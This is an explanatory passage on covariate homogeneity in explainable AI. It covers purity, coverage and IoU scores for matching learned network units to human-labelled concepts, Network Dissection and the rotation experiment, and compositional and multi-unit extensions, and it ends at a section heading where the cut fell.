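# Covariate homogeneity: measuring whether each learned unit stands for one human concept

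## What does covariate homogeneity measure?

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make machine learning models understandable to people. Many explanations of a model consist of smaller parts, such as a neuron that responds to wheels or a group of image patches that all seem to show the same kind of feather. Covariate homogeneity measures how consistently such a part represents one concept that people already have a name for. For example, a "beak detector" in an explanation of a bird classifier has high homogeneity if it responds to beaks and little else, and low homogeneity if it also responds to legs and twigs. Anyone who trusts the label of the low-homogeneity detector will misread every prediction in which it responded to a twig.

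In statistics, a "covariate" is a variable that helps to predict something. Here it means any feature that appears in an explanation, whether that feature is an input to the model, such as a pixel, or something the model has learned, such as a beak detector. A "unit" is any learned element that has a score or a membership on each input, and a "concept" is a property that people can name and annotate, such as "beak" or "red".

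### The definition and its source

The term "covariate homogeneity" comes from *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations. The reviewers searched the titles of papers published from 2014 to 2020 at twelve large computer science conferences for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers and kept 494 after removing items such as workshop papers and tutorials. Of these, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a method for explaining a machine learning model. The reviewers searched these papers for quantitative metrics and sorted those that need no user study into named groups.

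One group is covariate homogeneity, which they define as how consistently a covariate in an explanation represents a "predefined human-interpretable concept". They list 24 papers under it. The calculations vary considerably (some measure overlap or distance, others purity or mutual information), so covariate homogeneity has no single formula.

The review also gives a reason to want such scores. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method, a third supported it only with anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. For a supposed beak detector, that would be a few selected patches that all show beaks. A homogeneity score is instead based on a count over a whole dataset.

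Nauta and colleagues grouped the metrics by twelve properties of a good explanation, called the "Co-12". Six of the properties concern the explanation's content, three concern its presentation and three concern its user.

| Property | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs have identical explanations |
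| Continuity | Whether similar inputs have similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | How well it distinguishes this outcome from others |
| Covariate complexity | How hard its features are to understand |
| Compactness | Its size |
| Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Confidence | Whether it includes probabilities, and how accurate they are |
| Context | Its relevance to the user's needs |
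| Coherence | Its agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs |
| Controllability | How far the user can correct it or interact with it |

Homogeneity belongs mainly to covariate complexity. A person can understand a unit that reliably marks beaks and use it to explain why the model chose one species over another. A unit that marks beaks, twigs and some shadows is much harder to use this way.

But the reviewers also count homogeneity towards coherence, because the concepts are "predefined". Before the measurement starts, somebody lists the concepts that people thought worth naming. A high score therefore shows both that the unit is easy to grasp and that it matches a distinction people already made.

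A unit can be immediately understandable to a person and still score badly on covariate homogeneity. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, point out that a unit may capture a colour, texture or shape that has a clear meaning but no annotation in the dataset. They therefore regard annotation-based scores as closely related to coherence, and suggest complementing them with user studies or visual inspection.

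Covariate homogeneity is separate from correctness, which is whether an explanation matches what the model does. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is correct about the model, although it clashes with what people expect. A "snow" unit in that classifier could have perfect homogeneity if the concept list included snow and very low homogeneity if the list held only parts of animals, but the classifier would be equally bad in both cases.

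"Homogeneity" also has other meanings. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), it means whether a quality of explanations, such as faithfulness to the model, is the same across different groups of people. In the clustering literature, it is an entropy-based score for how well a whole set of clusters predicts known classes, and *External Clustering Validation by the Homogeneity-Parsimony Trade-off* (Tiffeau-Mayer, 2026) uses it in this sense.

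### Kinds of unit

The most familiar unit is a neuron, which computes one number from its inputs. Many image networks repeat the same computation at every position in the image, producing a map of numbers called a channel. A channel might be active wherever a wheel appears.

A prototype is a learned reference pattern. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network. The network turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region, and compares every prototype with every vector. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and classifies the image from those values. The user sees each prototype as an image patch, so the explanation takes the form "this region looks like that red crest".

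A cluster is a set of inputs that an algorithm has grouped by similarity, such as patches that mostly show beaks. An input usually either belongs to a cluster or doesn't. The patches most similar to a prototype also form a cluster. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025), a framework for evaluating prototype explanations, uses the purity of these clusters to measure covariate complexity.

Some models compress their input into a short list of numbers, called latent dimensions. In a model of faces, one dimension might control only the smile. According to Nauta and colleagues, an ideal dimension carries much information about one concept and none about the others.

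The newest kind of unit in common use is the sparse autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations with a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers build them because neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and they hope the features will not. In a language model, one feature might be active on the names of news organisations such as Reuters and CNN.

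### What a measurement needs

Every version of the measurement needs unit activations, concept annotations and a score that compares them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use about the simplest version in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They represent each unit as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every image on which the unit's activation is above zero. Each concept gets a similar row, with a one for every image that human annotators marked as showing it. Any standard score for comparing two such rows can then measure how well the unit matches the concept.

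Each part of the measure can be defined in different ways. For example, "active" can mean any activation above zero or only the few strongest activations. The published purity figures for PIP-Net, another prototype network, use only the ten image patches most similar to each prototype, so they don't cover weaker matches.

Another limit is that a unit can match only concepts that somebody has labelled. Much of the work on prototypes uses CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, because it includes the locations of body parts and labels for 312 attributes. The score also determines which errors count, as a small example shows.

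### Purity and coverage

Suppose 20 of 100 image patches show a beak. A unit is active on 10 of the 100, of which eight show a beak and two show a leg.

| | Beak | No beak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Unit inactive | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Purity is the share of the unit's active patches that show its best-matching concept (8/10, or 0.8). Coverage is the share of the concept's patches on which the unit is active (8/20, or 0.4). In classification, these two quantities are called precision and recall. In clustering, coverage is called "inverse purity".

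When this unit is active, "beak" is usually the right word, but the unit misses 12 of the 20 beaks, so a beak may well be present when it is inactive.

A purity of 0.8 is informative here only because beaks are fairly rare. A unit active at random would have a purity of about 0.2 for "beak". If 90 of the 100 patches showed feathers, a random unit would reach 0.9 for "feathers" without having learned anything.

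Purity and coverage also depend on the threshold. If a stricter threshold leaves the unit active on only four patches, all with beaks, purity rises to 1 and coverage falls to 0.2. At the other extreme, a unit active on every patch has full coverage but a purity of 0.2. Many studies therefore combine the two numbers. Klotz and colleagues use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of purity and coverage, which is about 0.53 for the original unit. Intersection over union is another common measure that penalises both kinds of error.

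### One concept per unit, one unit per concept

People often speak of a "one-to-one" match between units and concepts, which conflates two requirements. Each unit should represent only one concept, and each concept should appear in only one unit. A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

If the example had a second unit, active only on the 12 beak patches that the original unit missed, its purity would be 1, and the original unit's would still be 0.8. Both would deserve the label "beak", but neither alone would be the model's beak detector, because the concept is split between them. By contrast, a single unit active on all 20 beak patches and on 20 leg patches would have a coverage of 1 but a purity of only 0.5. Nauta and Seifert give a starker example of the same fault, in which a classifier that must report whether a picture contains "sun or dog" could use a single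 prototype for both.

As the review defines it, covariate homogeneity measures only whether each unit holds one concept, so duplicate units do not lower it. Nauta and Seifert cite a count of more than 200 identical or visually similar prototypes in ProtoPNet, and every one of those could be pure. The Co-12 scheme treats such duplicates as redundancy, under compactness. Tiffeau-Mayer proves a general version of this point for clusters. Splitting clusters further can never lower their homogeneity score, in the clustering sense, and putting every patch in its own cluster makes that score perfect but the clustering useless. Splitting can also never raise the companion score, parsimony, which penalises scattering a class over several clusters.

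A concept can be spread over several units in more than one way. In the beak example, each unit covers some of the cases, and a beak is present if either is active. Klotz and colleagues describe another way, in which "striped belly" is split between a unit for stripes and a unit for bellies. The stripe unit is also active on striped wings, and the belly unit on plain bellies, so each has poor purity for "striped belly" even though a striped belly is present exactly when both are active.

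This affects how researchers look for concepts spread across several units. Klotz and colleagues' matching procedure treats a group of units as active when any member is, which suits the beak example better than their own striped-belly example. With groups of up to three units, it consistently beat the best single unit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, require all members to be active. In one of their sparse autoencoders for images, the F1 score for "tench", a kind of fish, rose from 0.446 with one unit to 0.768 with five, so testing only single units would have made the concept look poorly learned.

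Zhang and colleagues also show that the match can depend on whether the search starts from a concept or a unit. Suppose that 40 of the 100 patches show a head, including all 20 that show a beak, and that one unit is active on exactly those 40 while no other unit responds to any of them. This unit is then the best match for "beak", but the concept that best matches the unit is "head".

They tried such round trips on 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, with concepts such as "begins with s" and "begins with st". For each concept they took the most selective unit that was active on at least 70% of the concept's cases. The round trip returned to the starting concept for only 0.3% of the concepts. The test was hard because spelling concepts nest inside one another, as "begins with st" does inside "begins with s", and a vocabulary of unrelated objects might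 well do better. Many of the units still had a recognisable subject. The unit for the letter b was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and in general the units were closer to "has this letter near the start" than to "begins with this letter".

Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether a unit mixes several concepts depends on the human vocabulary. This is also true in the beak example, where the two leg patches count as errors because the list has separate entries for "beak" and "leg". If the list had a single entry for "thin, hard body part" instead, the unit's purity would be 10/10.

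## How is a unit's overlap with a labelled concept scored?

If a unit in an image model stands for "beak", the places where it is active should match the places people have marked as a beak. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into the best-known overlap score. The method works on any convolutional network and needs no extra training, only a run of the network over a large set of labelled images.

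### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues merged five collections of annotated photographs into one, which they named Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". It contains 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts, according to slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, also titled *Network Dissection* (2017). The concepts fall into six categories.

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
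| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words appear in more than one category. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. Most other labels apply to individual pixels, and a program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues ignored positions such as "left", removed 29 overly general words such as "machine", and kept only concepts with at least ten images.

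### From activation map to score

The method first runs the network on every Broden image and records each channel's activation map, a coarse grid of numbers. For each channel, it then finds the level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all grid positions in the dataset. Because each channel has its own level, a channel with generally large activations gains no advantage.

Next, the map has to match the image in size. Interpolation fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbours, and the pixels at or above the channel's level become its active region, *M*. The pixels labelled with the concept form a second region, *L*. The score is the intersection over union of the two:

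IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Both sums run over images. The numerator counts the pixels in both regions, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one. The division comes after the summing, so the result is a single ratio for the whole dataset, and a close-up of a beak affects it more than a distant bird does.

The beak unit from the earlier example was active on eight beak patches and two leg patches, and missed 12 other beak patches. Counted in patches rather than pixels, its IoU is 8/(8 + 2 + 12) = 8/22, or about 0.36. Its F1 score was 0.53. F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank matches in the same order when computed on the same regions.

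Bau and colleagues include in the sums only images with at least one label from the concept's category. Many Broden images have no labels for parts, for example, so a unit's activity on them can't count for or against "beak".

*Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to networks for chest X-rays but departs from this rule by summing only over images that contain the concept. If each patch in the beak example were a separate image, the two leg patches would drop out and the score would rise to 8/20, or 0.40, however many other leg images the unit was active on.

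In the last step, Bau and colleagues use the scores to label units. They count a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the unit with the highest-scoring one. They then count the different labels in a layer and call this the number of "unique detectors", so ten units labelled "dog" add only one to the count.

### A ceiling on the score

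The 0.5% rule fixes the size of a unit's active region in advance, which limits how high the score can go. Suppose a unit is active on a share *q* of the pixels and a concept covers a share *p*. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller region, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. Therefore:

IoU ≤ min(p, q) / max(p, q)

In the beak example, *q* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.2, so the ceiling is 0.5. Even a unit whose ten active patches all showed beaks would score only 10/20.

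With *q* at 0.005, no unit can reach a score of 0.04 for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. If beaks covered 20% of the pixels, the highest possible score would be 0.025, so even a unit active only on beaks would fail. No unit can pass for a concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels either, because too much of the unit's active region must lie outside the concept.

The same arithmetic gives the purity that a unit needs in order to pass.

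| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Purity needed for an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.025 | Cannot pass |

So the cut-off is lenient for small things and strict for large ones. Two units with the same IoU may differ greatly in purity if one matches "lamp" and the other "sky".

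These figures are approximate because the sums include only images labelled for the concept's category, so both *p* and *q* depend on the category. The average texture has 140 images, which is about 0.2% of Broden but roughly one in 47 (2%) of the images with texture labels. A unit that responds mainly to textures will also be active on more than 0.5% of the pixels in those images.

The activation threshold affects the labels as well as the scores. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the threshold from 0.25% to 4% of locations. Thresholds stricter than 0.5% missed some objects, while looser ones gave more units general labels such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at looser settings the best match for both was "brown".

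The ceiling explains part of this. With eleven colour names, the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. At the 0.5% threshold, a unit needs a purity of about 74% to be matched to such a colour. At the 4% threshold, it needs only 13%, hardly more than the 9% a randomly active unit would have.

### Comparing networks

Bau and colleagues designed the score to compare networks, and they first applied it to image classifiers from the mid-2010s. The smallest, AlexNet, has five convolutional layers. They tested copies of it trained to name objects in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures, and others trained to name scenes such as "kitchen" or "coast" in the Places collections.

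In both kinds of AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the early layers, and objects and parts became common in the last one. Zhou and colleagues counted the units that human raters could interpret in the Places version. In the first layer, 36 of 57 such units concerned colours and two concerned objects. In the fifth, 12 of 194 concerned colours and 114 objects.

The number of unique detectors also rose with depth across architectures. Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and Torralba give the number of unique detectors for objects in the last convolutional layer of ResNet and AlexNet in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*.

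| Network | Training images | Units that detect an object | Distinct objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Training on scenes produced more distinct object detectors than training on objects, in both architectures. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene consists of several objects, so recognising a kitchen may depend on finding a stove and a sink.

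Part of ResNet's lead is due to size, since its last layer has 2,048 channels and AlexNet's has 256. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first. Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, which produced many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

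The training task also affected which concepts the units detected. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour.

Accuracy poorly predicted these differences. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy on Places from about 50.0% to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors. Khakzar and colleagues also found that giving rare diseases more weight when training their X-ray networks raised the number of detectors from 65 to 100 without improving classification.

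### The rotation experiment

A layer of 256 units describes each location in an image by 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. Any other direction in that space is a weighted sum of the units and can be treated as a unit itself. Earlier research had found no difference in meaning between single units and random sums. If that were right, labelling a unit a "beak detector" would not show that the unit is special, since an arbitrary sum would have earned a label just as easily.

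Bau and colleagues tested this on the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. They randomly rotated the 256 axes, replacing each unit with a mixture of all of them, and scored the mixtures as if they were units. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. If every direction were equally interpretable, the mixtures would have matched about as many concepts as the original units, though different ones. With partial rotations, the number declined steadily as the rotation increased.

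The rotation destroys no information. Suppose one unit responds only to beaks and another only to legs, and a rotation replaces them with their sum and their difference (both scaled down slightly). The sum is active on both beaks and legs, so its purity for "beak" is low. But adding the sum and the difference recovers the beak unit, and subtracting them recovers the leg unit. The next layer of a network can likewise undo any rotation by including the reverse rotation in its weights, which leaves the network's output unchanged.

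Zhou and colleagues checked that training can find such a solution. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones, with and without a random rotation between the two. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, and the number of unique detectors fell in both networks.

The experiment therefore indicates that training had aligned concepts with single units far more than chance would, and that this alignment was not necessary for accuracy.

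A handful of top images can make a mixture look purer than it is, which may explain why earlier researchers saw no difference. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture whose most strongly activating images all appear to contain heads, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit for heads.

But the result depends on the architecture. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the test on three ImageNet networks. Rotation again reduced the share of interpretable units in an ordinary ResNet-50. It made no difference in a ResNet-50 without the ReLU function at the end of each block, and it increased the share in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks an activation function there.

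Godfrey and colleagues trace this to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, one unit at a time. Reordering or rescaling the units before ReLU is equivalent to making a corresponding change after it, but mixing them is not, so ReLU sets the individual units apart from other directions. Without ReLU, nothing in that layer singles out the units. The models without ReLU also matched far fewer concepts at every rotation, so looking for concepts unit by unit may be the wrong approach for such layers.

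Even where single units beat random directions, other directions may do better still. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, found that the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on Places matched 204 distinct concepts. Principal component analysis, which rotates the axes towards the directions of greatest variation, gave directions that matched only 63. But 512 directions that they trained to form sparse, well-separated clusters matched up to 269.

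### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that Network Dissection's quantitative results are much weaker than its reputation suggests. The best example units have an IoU of only about 0.3, and Bau and colleagues give no reason for setting the cut-off as low as 0.04. Freiesleben adds that few of ResNet's units pass even this cut-off, that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and that as many as 37 units match "airplane".

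Bau, Zhou and colleagues' project page for *Network Dissection* shows 30 selected units with modest IoU scores, from 0.058 to 0.293. A unit with an IoU of 0.3 can still be right much more than 30% of the time. If the concept covers 1% of the pixels and the unit is active on 0.5%, then at an IoU of 0.3, 69% of the active region lies on the concept (purity) and 35% of the concept is covered (coverage). Most of the shortfall from a perfect IoU of 1 comes from the small active region, which can cover at most half of the concept.

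A score of 0.04 is also further from chance than it looks. A unit active on 0.5% of the pixels passes only if its purity is at least eight times what random activity would give, whatever the size of the concept. But if the concept covers only 1% of the pixels, the same unit can pass with 88% of its active region outside the concept, and few people would call such a unit a detector.

A passing score does not show that the network has singled the concept out. In the rotation experiment, random mixtures of units produced a fifth as many unique detectors as the real units did, so some directions pass by chance.

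Freiesleben's claim that few units pass does not fit the published counts. In ResNet's last layer, 858 of the 2,048 channels (42%) passed for an object concept after training on ImageNet, and 774 (38%) after training on Places, before counting scenes, parts or textures. In the ResNet18 that Doumanoglou and colleagues studied, 414 of the 512 units (81%) passed. Freiesleben's claim about concepts is better supported, since those 414 units matched only 204 of Broden's 1,197 concepts. The 37 airplane units show redundancy rather than impurity.

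Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by stating that a different value changes the number of detectors in every network but not the networks' ranking. Khakzar and colleagues likewise treat the comparison between models as the real result and the absolute count as a product of the cut-off. This is a good defence of the rankings, but it doesn't support a statement such as "42% of the units detect objects", because that percentage would change with the cut-off.

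The choice of cut-off can also change which set of units ranks higher. Doumanoglou and colleagues add up the results at every cut-off from 0 to 1, which amounts to summing the units' IoU scores. At a cut-off of 0.04, 414 of ResNet18's own units passed, against 407 of the learned directions. Without a cut-off, the learned directions led, with a total of 52.5 against 34.6 for the better of two versions. Many of the network's own units had evidently passed by a small margin.

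A total of this kind can also mislead because it counts a concept again each time another direction matches it. In EfficientNet, another image classifier, the directions from principal component analysis had a higher total than the learned ones (48.0 against 40.4). When Doumanoglou and colleagues counted each concept only once, at its best score, the total was 3.1 for principal component analysis and 19.1 for the learned directions. Hundreds of directions had matched the same few concepts. A fair comparison therefore needs both the summed scores and the number of distinct concepts.

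### IoU in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the score, often with labels from different sources. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces Broden-style annotations with regions drawn by segmentation models, which can outline almost anything a user names. For one group of activations, the average IoU was 0.077 with human annotations and between 0.19 and 0.28 with these models. A low score may therefore partly reflect the annotations. The first paper's labels can also combine several concepts, as can the labels in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), whose method searches for the combination with the highest possible IoU.

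*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) applies IoU to sparse autoencoders, using it to choose the images that illustrate a feature. The method measures the overlap between the feature's active region and clusters that the model forms, then ranks images by this overlap multiplied by the average activation. In some of its examples, the activation rises from one image to the next while the overlap falls, so the most strongly activating image isn't necessarily the best illustration. Because the clusters come from the model and not from people, a high overlap shows agreement with the model's own groupings, which may not have names.

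*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) returns to human labels, from one of the collections that went into Broden, but scores features by F1. For each concept, it takes the highest F1 of any feature and divides it by the F1 of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to find the concept from the same activations. The division adjusts for concepts that are hard to outline from those activations. If the probe reaches only 0.5 for "beak", a feature with an F1 of 0.4 still gets a high score of 0.8.

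## What can a low overlap score mean?

Network Dissection compares one unit with one labelled concept at a time. If even the best match is poor, the unit may just be noisy. But it may also respond to a combination of concepts, or the network may spread a concept over several units. The concept may also be missing from the vocabulary, or the vocabulary's concepts may be narrower or broader than what the unit responds to.

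### Combinations of concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) replaces the single label with a formula that joins concepts by AND, OR and NOT. One unit in an image classifier best matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula defines a region, as a single concept does. OR merges two labelled regions, AND keeps only the pixels with both labels, and AND NOT removes the second region from the first.

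Mu and Andreas use beam search because there are too many formulas to try. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then extends each of the ten with every other concept, scores the results and keeps the best ten. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a set length.

They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. The average IoU was 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, a rise of 68%. One unit was labelled "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, which rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, so the unit seems to detect sports grounds, and "bullring" was only the nearest single label.

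A longer formula can raise the score while describing the unit less well. Suppose that six of the 100 patches in the beak example show a leg and no beak, and that the unit is active on two of these six. "Beak" has an IoU of 8/22, or 0.36, and "beak OR leg" has 10/26, or 0.38. Adding a concept with OR raises the IoU if the number of active patches it newly covers, divided by the number of inactive patches it newly covers, is greater than the current IoU. Here that ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. Lower scores are easier to raise this way, so long formulas are least trustworthy for low-scoring units, which seem to need them most.

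Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and one of its units shows that a high score can mean little. The unit's formula had an IoU of 0.586, but it required only that the first sentence contain a noun and that the second lack the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody". Most pairs of sentences meet these conditions, and Mu and Andreas marked the unit "unclear".

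Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, propose a score that doesn't automatically rise with formula length. Among images with a region that matches the formula, Detection Accuracy is the share in which the unit's active region overlaps the matching region at all, so it is coverage counted in images. If each patch in the beak example is an image, Detection Accuracy falls from 8/20 (0.40) for "beak" to 10/26 (0.38) for "beak OR leg", even though IoU rises.

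They compared single concepts with three-concept formulas in four networks. The longer formula scored higher on IoU for at least 99.8% of the units in every network, but higher on Detection Accuracy for between 43% and 61%. They then used Detection Accuracy to decide when to stop adding concepts, which left 245 of ResNet-18's 512 units with a single label. They inspected these labels and judged that 179 summed up the longer formula the ordinary search had found. Detection Accuracy is best read alongside purity, because it ignores activity outside the formula and would be 1 for a unit active everywhere.

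In the image classifiers, these formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, whereas in the sentence network Mu and Andreas counted any activation above zero. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a separate formula in each. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. Mu and Andreas had judged that 31% of a sample of 128 units responded to unrelated concepts in the top range. La Rosa and colleagues judged that about 85% did so across all five ranges, though they caution that such judgements are subjective.

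Their results for the lower ranges also show that a high score can be misleading. The average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest, but the formulas in the lowest range were mostly unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". Units in untrained networks had formulas of the same kind. Such a formula covers so much of an image that even random activity overlaps with it, so an untrained network is a useful baseline for any formula's score.

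A low score can also occur because the search missed a better formula. Beam search extends only the highest-scoring candidates, so it can miss two concepts that fit a unit well together but poorly alone, as "striped" and "belly" might. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* reports that 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available when the vocabulary contained overlapping concepts.

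### Concepts spread over several units

Sometimes no unit matches "beak" well because several units share the work. This might explain some of the three quarters of Broden's concepts that, by Freiesleben's account, match no unit at all. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested the idea by learning, for each concept, how much weight to give every filter (channel) in a layer. The predicted region for a concept is:

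M = σ(Σ wₖ · [Aₖ > Tₖ])

The bracket is 1 where filter *k* is above its usual 0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere, *wₖ* is the filter's weight, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel belongs to the predicted region if this value is above 0.5, meaning the weighted sum is positive.

In the beak example, the original unit has an IoU of 0.36. A second unit that is active only on the 12 missed beaks has an IoU of 12/20, or 0.60. A combination with a positive weight on each unit is active on all 20 beaks and two legs, so its IoU is 20/22, or 0.91. Adding a leg detector with a large negative weight could remove the two leg errors.

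Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights for combining filters on one set of images and measured IoU on another. They also chose the best single filter on the first set, so the comparison was fair. Across 682 concepts in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the Net2Vec combination did at least as well as the best filter for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. Most of the exceptions had few training images or covered less than 1% of the image, which made the weights hard to learn. A lower score for the combination is therefore weak evidence that one filter represents the whole concept.

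Combining filters improved performance by a factor of two to four in networks trained with labels, and by a factor of five to six in networks trained without them. Fong and Vedaldi infer that networks trained without labels spread concepts more widely. If so, Bau and colleagues may have found few object detectors in such networks partly because they searched one unit at a time.

But some of the gain probably comes from the threshold. For colours, combinations did up to four times as well as single filters, and performance peaked at 128 filters, compared with 16 for objects and eight for parts. The average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, while the threshold leaves each filter active on only 0.5%, so covering that colour would take at least 18 filters even if each one detected it perfectly.

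Net2Vec adds filters together, but units can also be combined so that each one rules out some inputs without the concept. Zhang and colleagues explain why this is sometimes necessary. A ReLU unit in a sparse autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. For a finite set of inputs, one unit can isolate a concept only if the concept's convex hull (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points) does not touch the convex hull of everything else. A group of units that must all be active can isolate the concept as long as no other input lies inside the concept's hull. On artificial data, the best single unit detected a concept surrounded by others with an F1 of 0.405, and seven units together reached 0.887.

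They also looked for such intersections in sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B. They took 120 pairs of units that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For each pair, they gave another language model 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) that activated both units and 30 that did not, and it wrote a short rule to tell them apart. On new tokens, the rule had an F1 above 0.7 for 37 pairs (31%), although the intersection almost never matched an existing unit. For example, one unit was active on forms of "add" and another on verbs for arranging and sorting. Their intersection contained verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete", and its rule had an F1 of 0.94.

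In seven of the 37 cases, the language model found nothing in common between the two units, yet their intersection was a clear concept. Scoring the units one at a time would not reveal that concept. But units that are often active together don't always have a meaningful intersection. Six of the 120 intersections had no describable pattern, including one whose units were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance.

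### Concepts missing from the vocabulary

Even a consistent unit scores badly if nobody labelled what it detects. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey of such methods, says Network Dissection makes the strong assumption that a comprehensive set of labelled concepts is available.

A unit that detects one concept can look mixed if the dataset has no label for that concept, because the search can only combine existing labels. Mu and Andreas found a unit that matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a random mixture. The images suggest that the unit detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. Of the 88 units they judged meaningful, 28 had a visible common theme but no obvious link between the words in the formula.

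If a score is low because the right label is missing, a researcher can add it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* describes a unit whose best formula joined "trade name" and "brand name", with an IoU of 0.093. Its images seemed to show shops and shop windows, which the labels did not include. The researchers added these concepts and used a segmentation model to outline them. The search then found a formula that included them, and the score rose. Adding a wrong concept does little harm because the search drops any concept that overlaps less well. Still, a larger vocabulary makes accidental matches more likely, so a researcher should confirm the new label on images that were not used to choose it.

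An unsuitable vocabulary does not always produce a low score. The same paper tested a classifier of bird species using photographs and labels of ordinary scenes. One of the best-matching concepts was "pool table", which is unrelated to the classifier's task but had an IoU of 0.328, higher than most genuine detectors achieve. "Car", also unrelated, scored 0.22.

Adding words to the list of human concepts can't raise every low score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as a reusable piece of information that need not have a natural human description. It adds that concepts that matter to a model but fit no human category remain underexplored.

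### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

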